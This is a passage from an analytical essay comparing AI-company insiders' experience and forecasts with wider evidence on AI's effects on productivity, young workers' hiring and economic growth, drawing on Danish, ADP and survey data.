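But pay is an indirect measure of output. If AI makes someone 3% more productive and the employer passes on a fifth of the gain, pay rises by 0.6%, which the study could not have detected. Recorded hours might not change either, because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. The results do make very large gains unlikely. If users had become 50% more productive and received a fifth of the gain, their pay would have risen by 10%.

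The records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so they cover chatbot use. They still show how much employers can influence adoption. About 41% of workers used chatbots where the employer had no policy, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged chatbot use, paid for a business version and offered training. Employers who expected larger benefits may have been more likely to do all three, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

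Some users also moved to new occupations, often IT support or clerical work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. People often change occupation because the new job pays better, so AI may have had little to do with the faster growth. Too few users moved to affect the average.

### From time saved to national productivity

The Danish results can help turn individual savings into an estimate for a whole economy. A common way to do this multiplies three numbers:

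rise in productivity = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours saved × labour's share of costs

Suppose 45% of workers use AI, they save 5% of their hours, and labour is 60% of costs. Of every $100 spent on production, $60 goes to labour, including $27 to people who use AI. Saving 5% of their time is worth $1.35, so the economy can produce the same amount for about 1.4% less, assuming that users earn average wages and do something equally valuable with the time they save.

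Surveys of the whole economy can supply the share of workers who use AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American respondents used AI at work by mid-2025. National accounts supply labour's share of income. The share of hours saved is the hardest to measure, so it is the number a forecaster is most likely to take from an insider study.

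| Source of the estimate | Hours saved by users | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Danish workers | 3% | 0.8% |
| Worked example | 5% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's engineers, August 2025 | 33% | 9% |

The last row uses the economy's adoption rate and changes only the saving. If the forecaster also assumed that everyone used AI, as almost everyone does at an AI company, the estimate would rise to 20%.

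Even 5% may be too high if people don't use the saved time for work. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes one such case that Anthropic heard about when it interviewed its customers. An executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The staff were better off, but their employer's output had not changed.

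Users can also save time by making more work for their colleagues. Huxiu describes "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to other people to deal with. If someone saves an hour by sending an unedited report to 12 colleagues, and each spends ten minutes working out what it means, the company loses an hour overall, though a survey would still record the sender's saving.

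A 1.4% rise would be hard to see in national statistics. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons. A 9% rise would add about 2.5 points a year. No jump of that size has appeared, so the insiders' figure could apply to all users only if the J-curve effect hid most of the gain.

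So the national figures are compatible with the Danish estimate and probably with one several times larger. They are of little use for predicting the next few years, because the share of workers using AI and the share of hours they save are both still changing. If 90% of workers used AI and saved 10% of their hours, the same calculation would give 5.4%. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, expects modest gains over decades, while people who expect agents to take over whole jobs expect the share of hours saved to rise much further.

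### Young workers in exposed jobs

Wilmers and colleagues reported that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. The closest national comparison comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could speed up, then compared employment in the more exposed occupations with employment in the rest.

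The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 110. Nearly half of this gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

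Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little increase in the number who left. Employment grew by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly worked alongside it. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where interviewers began to write more about judgment and less about expertise in a field.

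In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory looked for similar effects in a government survey of households. They compared the quarter of workers whose jobs had the most observed AI use with the 30% whose jobs had none, such as cooks and lifeguards. They found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed, although they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

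The share of young people starting a new job each month stayed at about 2% for jobs without AI exposure. For the most exposed jobs, the average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university. People looking for a first job often have no previous occupation for the survey to record, which helps explain how hiring could fall without unemployment rising in exposed occupations.

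SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. It is harder to tell how much of these falls AI caused.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, at about the time the gap began to open. When borrowing is expensive, companies cut back on new projects, for which they often hire young programmers. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Either factor could have reduced the number of exposed jobs even without ChatGPT.

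In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for firm-wide hiring cuts mainly by comparing workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all its hiring by a fifth, its young programmers and young cashiers are affected equally, so only an extra cut in exposed jobs, such as programming, would count towards the estimate. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs.

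The method can't rule out every explanation other than AI. For example, a bank that faces higher interest rates may cancel its software projects but keep its branches open, which would hurt programmers more than cashiers. In the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap remained. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

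The same version weakened the comparison within firms. In its summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) says that after improvements to the data, those estimates still point the same way but depend more on the exact choice of method. The paper now emphasises the simple gap, which grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 19% figure is not comparable with the earlier 16%.

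Over-hiring is not a very convincing explanation for the decline among young workers in exposed occupations. By November 2022, these workers had already returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline took them below it. The gap also remains when the analysis leaves out technology firms and computer occupations. A company that had hired far too many people might cut below its old level for a while, but that is a poor explanation for a gap that was still growing in mid-2026.

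Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires. Young graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn at university, accounting for education also removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell which explanation is right from the payroll data alone.

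The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented in the sample, which includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. It therefore misses new firms, which could be hiring some of the young people older firms no longer want.

Massenkoff and McCrory did less to separate AI from other causes. They subtracted the trend in jobs without AI exposure, which removes anything that affected exposed and unexposed jobs equally. But a rise in interest rates can affect a software company much more than a restaurant, and their estimate would include that difference as an effect of AI.

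The Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which firms adopted chatbots. Early-career jobs also declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms adopting generative AI did not drive the decline. If AI were replacing young workers, we might expect the firms that used it to hire fewer of them than other firms did.

That is the best evidence against blaming AI, at least until the end of 2024, but it isn't conclusive. A firm can stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later. A firm that hasn't adopted AI can also hire fewer people because it has lost customers to a competitor that has. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems with this kind of comparison. I put moderate weight on AI as a cause of the American gap, and more on AI as a cause of its widening since 2025, when interest rates and the pandemic had become less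 plausible explanations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more cautious, judging the evidence inconclusive and claims about harm to particular groups premature.

### Customers who hired less

Employers can at least say why they hired fewer people. *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic conducted at 58 American companies. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

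Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that in most cases a company planned to expand while hiring fewer people than it once would have. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company planned to hire over 90% fewer reviewers after an agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

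Claims about how many people a company would otherwise have hired are hard to check. Huxiu mentions a start-up that said it would need four times as many staff without AI. The start-up may never have been able to afford them, in which case AI let it do more work without eliminating any jobs.

The companies mostly used AI to increase output. Where the benefit was clear, 55% of uses raised output, 19% cut costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that many companies cut back on contractors, particularly those abroad. A forecaster who relied on American payroll records, such as ADP's, would miss those losses.

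The most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising work. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. Law firms found that AI could draft some documents that junior lawyers used to write, so they had juniors develop their judgment by reviewing the drafts with senior colleagues. A firm that reorganises this way may need fewer juniors or train them differently, but it is too early to know which is more common.

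Anthropic chose these customers for variety, so the finding that two thirds of them hired less because of AI does not apply to American firms in general. Only about a quarter of American businesses used AI at all in autumn 2026. If two thirds of those had hired less because of it, that would be about 16% of businesses, and many of them use AI far less than the companies Anthropic interviewed. The interviewees may also have told Anthropic what they thought a supplier wanted to hear. But a company selling AI to nervous employees has little to gain from hearing that its customers hire fewer people, and the pattern of less hiring with few layoffs also appears in ADP's records, which Anthropic did not help collect.

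### Which changes have a counterpart

| Finding among insiders | Closest evidence elsewhere | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes programmers more productive | METR's second trial and Savelieva's study of Microsoft | Probably, but by much less |
| Commits per engineer rise fivefold | None | Not so far |
| Office staff outside engineering produce more | Danish workers save 3% of their time | Yes, but by much less |
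| Employers hire fewer juniors | ADP's records and Anthropic's customers | Yes, though the cause is uncertain |
| AI changes hiring without many layoffs | ADP's records and Anthropic's customers | Yes |
| Reorganised work brings the largest gains | Anthropic's customers | Perhaps, but only its customers have said so |

Junior hiring was not a leading indicator because the rest of the economy changed before the insiders did, though it otherwise looks like their best prediction. By July 2025, young workers in exposed occupations across the country were already 15% behind, while Anthropic's postings for junior technical jobs began to fall sharply only after December 2025.

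One possible reason is that Anthropic was growing so fast that it needed juniors for longer than other firms did. Earlier models may also have been good enough to replace some customer service staff, who are among the most exposed workers, long before they could replace a junior engineer at an AI company. Or something other than AI may have caused much of the early decline elsewhere, and the insiders' decline may be a separate event that other firms have yet to experience.

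If the third possibility is right, Anthropic's hiring still has some value as a warning. Researchers could check this by looking at software firms that began using agents heavily in 2026. If junior hiring at those firms drops sharply within a year or so, while similar firms that use few agents keep hiring juniors, Anthropic will have been ahead of the heavy users.

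## Whether insiders forecast AI better than outsiders

Insiders could still be good forecasters even if their workplaces are unusual. People who work with the newest models every day may know better than most what AI will do next, or they may overrate it because it is so useful in their own jobs. Surveys show how much insiders and outsiders disagree, and enough of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened for a first check on who was right.

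### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about the future.

| Question | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
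| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | over half | 5% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Everyone who answers the question about a Nobel-level discovery is forecasting the same event. But a programmer who expects AI to do 75% of their job and a care worker who expects 28% could both be right, because they are forecasting different jobs.

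Some of the gap therefore reflects who works at Anthropic. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 4% of American employment, while technical staff were 56% of Anthropic's. If people in technical jobs everywhere expected AI to be able to do 70% of their work, and everyone else expected 25%, the average would be 27% for the country and 50% for Anthropic, even though people in the same kind of job all agreed. In this invented example, the mix of jobs would explain about half of the actual gap.

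The public's results also exclude adults who answered "don't know". According to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they made up between 12% and 21% of the adults, depending on the question. If the analysis had included them, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have been only 31% to 34%. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

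### How answers become growth rates

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates of 17.1% and 5.4% from each respondent's other answers; respondents did not forecast these rates themselves. The calculation used an economic model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. The website The State of AI explains that AI can leave a task unchanged, speed it up, take it over or create new work for people. Answers about capability and adoption determine how many tasks AI affects, and answers about time savings determine how much more people produce on those tasks. The model also requires estimates of how often AI will work without a person and how easily people who lose their jobs will find others, because they produce nothing while they search.

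Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in growth. In a simplified calculation where AI speeds up tasks that fill 40% of working hours, output per hour rises by 25% if those tasks take half as long and by 43% if they take a quarter as long.

Insiders' own experience with AI is a weak basis for forecasting its effect on the whole economy. The developers METR studied misjudged how much time AI saved them even on their own tasks, and Anthropic's staff would have to apply their experience to jobs they have never done.

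The staff's median of 17.1% is even higher than growth in what Korinek and colleagues call their "extreme" scenario. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A chart published by Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, puts American GDP in January 2030 at $44.4 trillion in this scenario, about a third more than the $33.6 trillion expected without AI. The typical American's answers imply a much smaller gain of 10%, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

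Insiders gave a very different answer when researchers asked them about growth directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. This suggests that many insiders who expect very capable AI would not accept the growth rate that a model derives from their beliefs. However, the two surveys covered different people, so Anthropic's staff might not have said 2.5%.

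### Experience or selection

The staff may have high expectations because they have seen more. They use models before the public can, and within about a year they watched agents go from helping with code to working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The public may also expect more as it sees more. When the survey firm Morning Consult repeated the questions in late September, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. In the weeks between the two surveys, AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

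The other explanation is selection. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to an AI company, and might have given the same answers before they were hired. Owning shares gives them another reason to hold that expectation.

Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do on its own now and what share they expected it could do in 12 months, then linked their answers to records of how they used Claude. Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for the following year than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

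The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% of these users said AI could currently do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% said nearly all. The headline overstates these figures, which show only that about half of users put the share at 30% or more. The respondents were also unusual, with about 30% of them in computer and mathematical jobs.

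Claude users' views of what AI could do today varied with their experience, where they lived and how exposed their jobs were to AI, but they expected much the same progress over the next year. By contrast, Anthropic's staff and the public agreed about what AI could do today but disagreed about its future. If heavy use alone made people expect faster progress, Claude users in the most exposed jobs should have expected more progress than other users. They didn't, so heavy use alone probably doesn't explain the staff's answers. Early access to new models or selection might. The comparison is rough because everyone in the survey was a regular Claude user and four-year forecasts can differ more than one-year forecasts.

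Anthropic could learn more by surveying people when they accept a job and again a year later. If 85% of recruits expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they accepted, and 91% did a year later, working at Anthropic would account for only 6 points of the 52-point gap between staff and the public. A larger rise would be harder to interpret, because employees also spend that year among colleagues who expect rapid progress.

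A trial at ordinary firms would avoid this problem. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the volunteers unlimited use of agents and ask everyone the same questions before and after. If the half with agents came to expect much faster progress, experience would be the better explanation.

To know whether experience makes people's forecasts more accurate, we have to compare their old forecasts with what happened. People can become overconfident about a tool they use all day, and people who joined a company because they were optimistic may turn out to be right.

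### Forecasts of capability and revenue

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares how well different groups predicted AI's progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

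| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
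| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, so technical expertise was not enough to forecast accurately. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

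Insiders have an advantage in forecasting revenue because they can see orders months before outsiders learn about them. But revenue forecasts can also be too optimistic. Todd's median forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Outsiders did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI checked a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that most were close. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd's forecasts also improved after two mistakes were corrected: giving too little weight to the faster recent trend and measuring progress on tests in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Making that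 correction doesn't require working at an AI company.

Optimists also had an advantage in the period Todd studied, because AI progress sped up. Someone who always expected twice the recent trend would have done well without any special knowledge. We would need to see the same leaders' forecasts during a slowdown to tell whether they knew more or were just optimistic.

Insiders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code that year.

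The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction as wrong if the event happens late, whereas Todd treats company leaders as nearly right if events follow within a year or so. Todd's approach is better for judging a leading indicator, provided the delay is consistent. But a wait of one to three times the predicted period becomes a serious problem for longer forecasts. If that range applied to a five-year prediction, the event could take anywhere from five to 15 years.

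### Forecasts of growth and jobs

Forecasts of AI's effects depend on what employers, customers and governments will do with it, as well as on what it can do. Insiders have no obvious advantage in predicting how these groups will behave. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and American workers. Insiders therefore seem to reason about jobs much as everyone else does, but to start from a higher estimate of what AI will be able to do.

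Knowing more about AI could make a forecast of unemployment worse if the forecaster is wrong about how AI's capability affects jobs. Suppose AI will be able to do 70% of office work by 2030, but unemployment will rise by only one point because firms are slow to reorganise. Someone who expects one extra point of unemployment for every ten points of capability will predict a rise of seven points, even if they forecast capability perfectly. Someone who uses the same rule but thinks AI will manage only 20% of the work will predict a rise of two points, which is much closer.

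Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) of the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market appear small. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that began before generative AI spread. The forecasters' success is weak evidence of skill, because someone who had never heard of AI would have made the same forecast.

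Insiders' boldest growth forecasts are for later years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Amodei's suggestion that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30% or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, also expect an explosion in AI's capabilities, but they think it is much more reasonable to expect growth of 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years.

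Even if AI became infinitely fast at some work, the work left to people could limit economic growth. Suppose AI does half of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, but people still have to do the other half at their old speed. If every product needs both halves, output can only double. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 7% a year. Growth would be higher if AI took over more of the work each year, and lower if firms took longer to adopt it.

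Other economists seem to make a similar distinction. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists in the survey behind the 2.5% forecast gave, on average, a 61% chance of "moderate or rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI begins to do tasks that now take skilled people days. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five members of every group thought that little would change between 2026 and the end of 2030.

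### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Few insider forecasts about jobs have reached their target dates. One exception is a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working part-time at Google. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss.

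It is too early to fully judge a more important prediction. In May 2025, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. If American unemployment had risen steadily from 4.2% at the time to 10% by May 2030, it would have reached about 5.6% by July 2026. But employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades that month, according to Fortune (2026), and unemployment had not risen faster in the jobs where people use Claude most to automate tasks.

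Entry-level jobs are closer to Amodei's path. In ADP's payroll records, young workers in exposed occupations fell 19% behind between November 2022 and June 2026. If AI caused this whole gap and it keeps widening at the same rate, it will reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be a very large effect but still well short of half. The actual number of these jobs fell by only 11%, and at that rate it will be down about 22% by then.

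The decline could still become much faster than these projections suggest, since agents became widely useful only recently and adoption often speeds up after a slow start. But given these projections, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the full 50%. Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so he can't be proved wrong if it doesn't. If he had given a probability, such as a 30% chance by May 2030, we could score his forecast alongside others.

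McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is more cautious. In July 2026, he wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". He pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks in any occupation, and that complex work still needs people to direct AI and catch its mistakes. His forecast can be checked in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's deadline. Both forecasts could be right if most of the job losses come after 2027.
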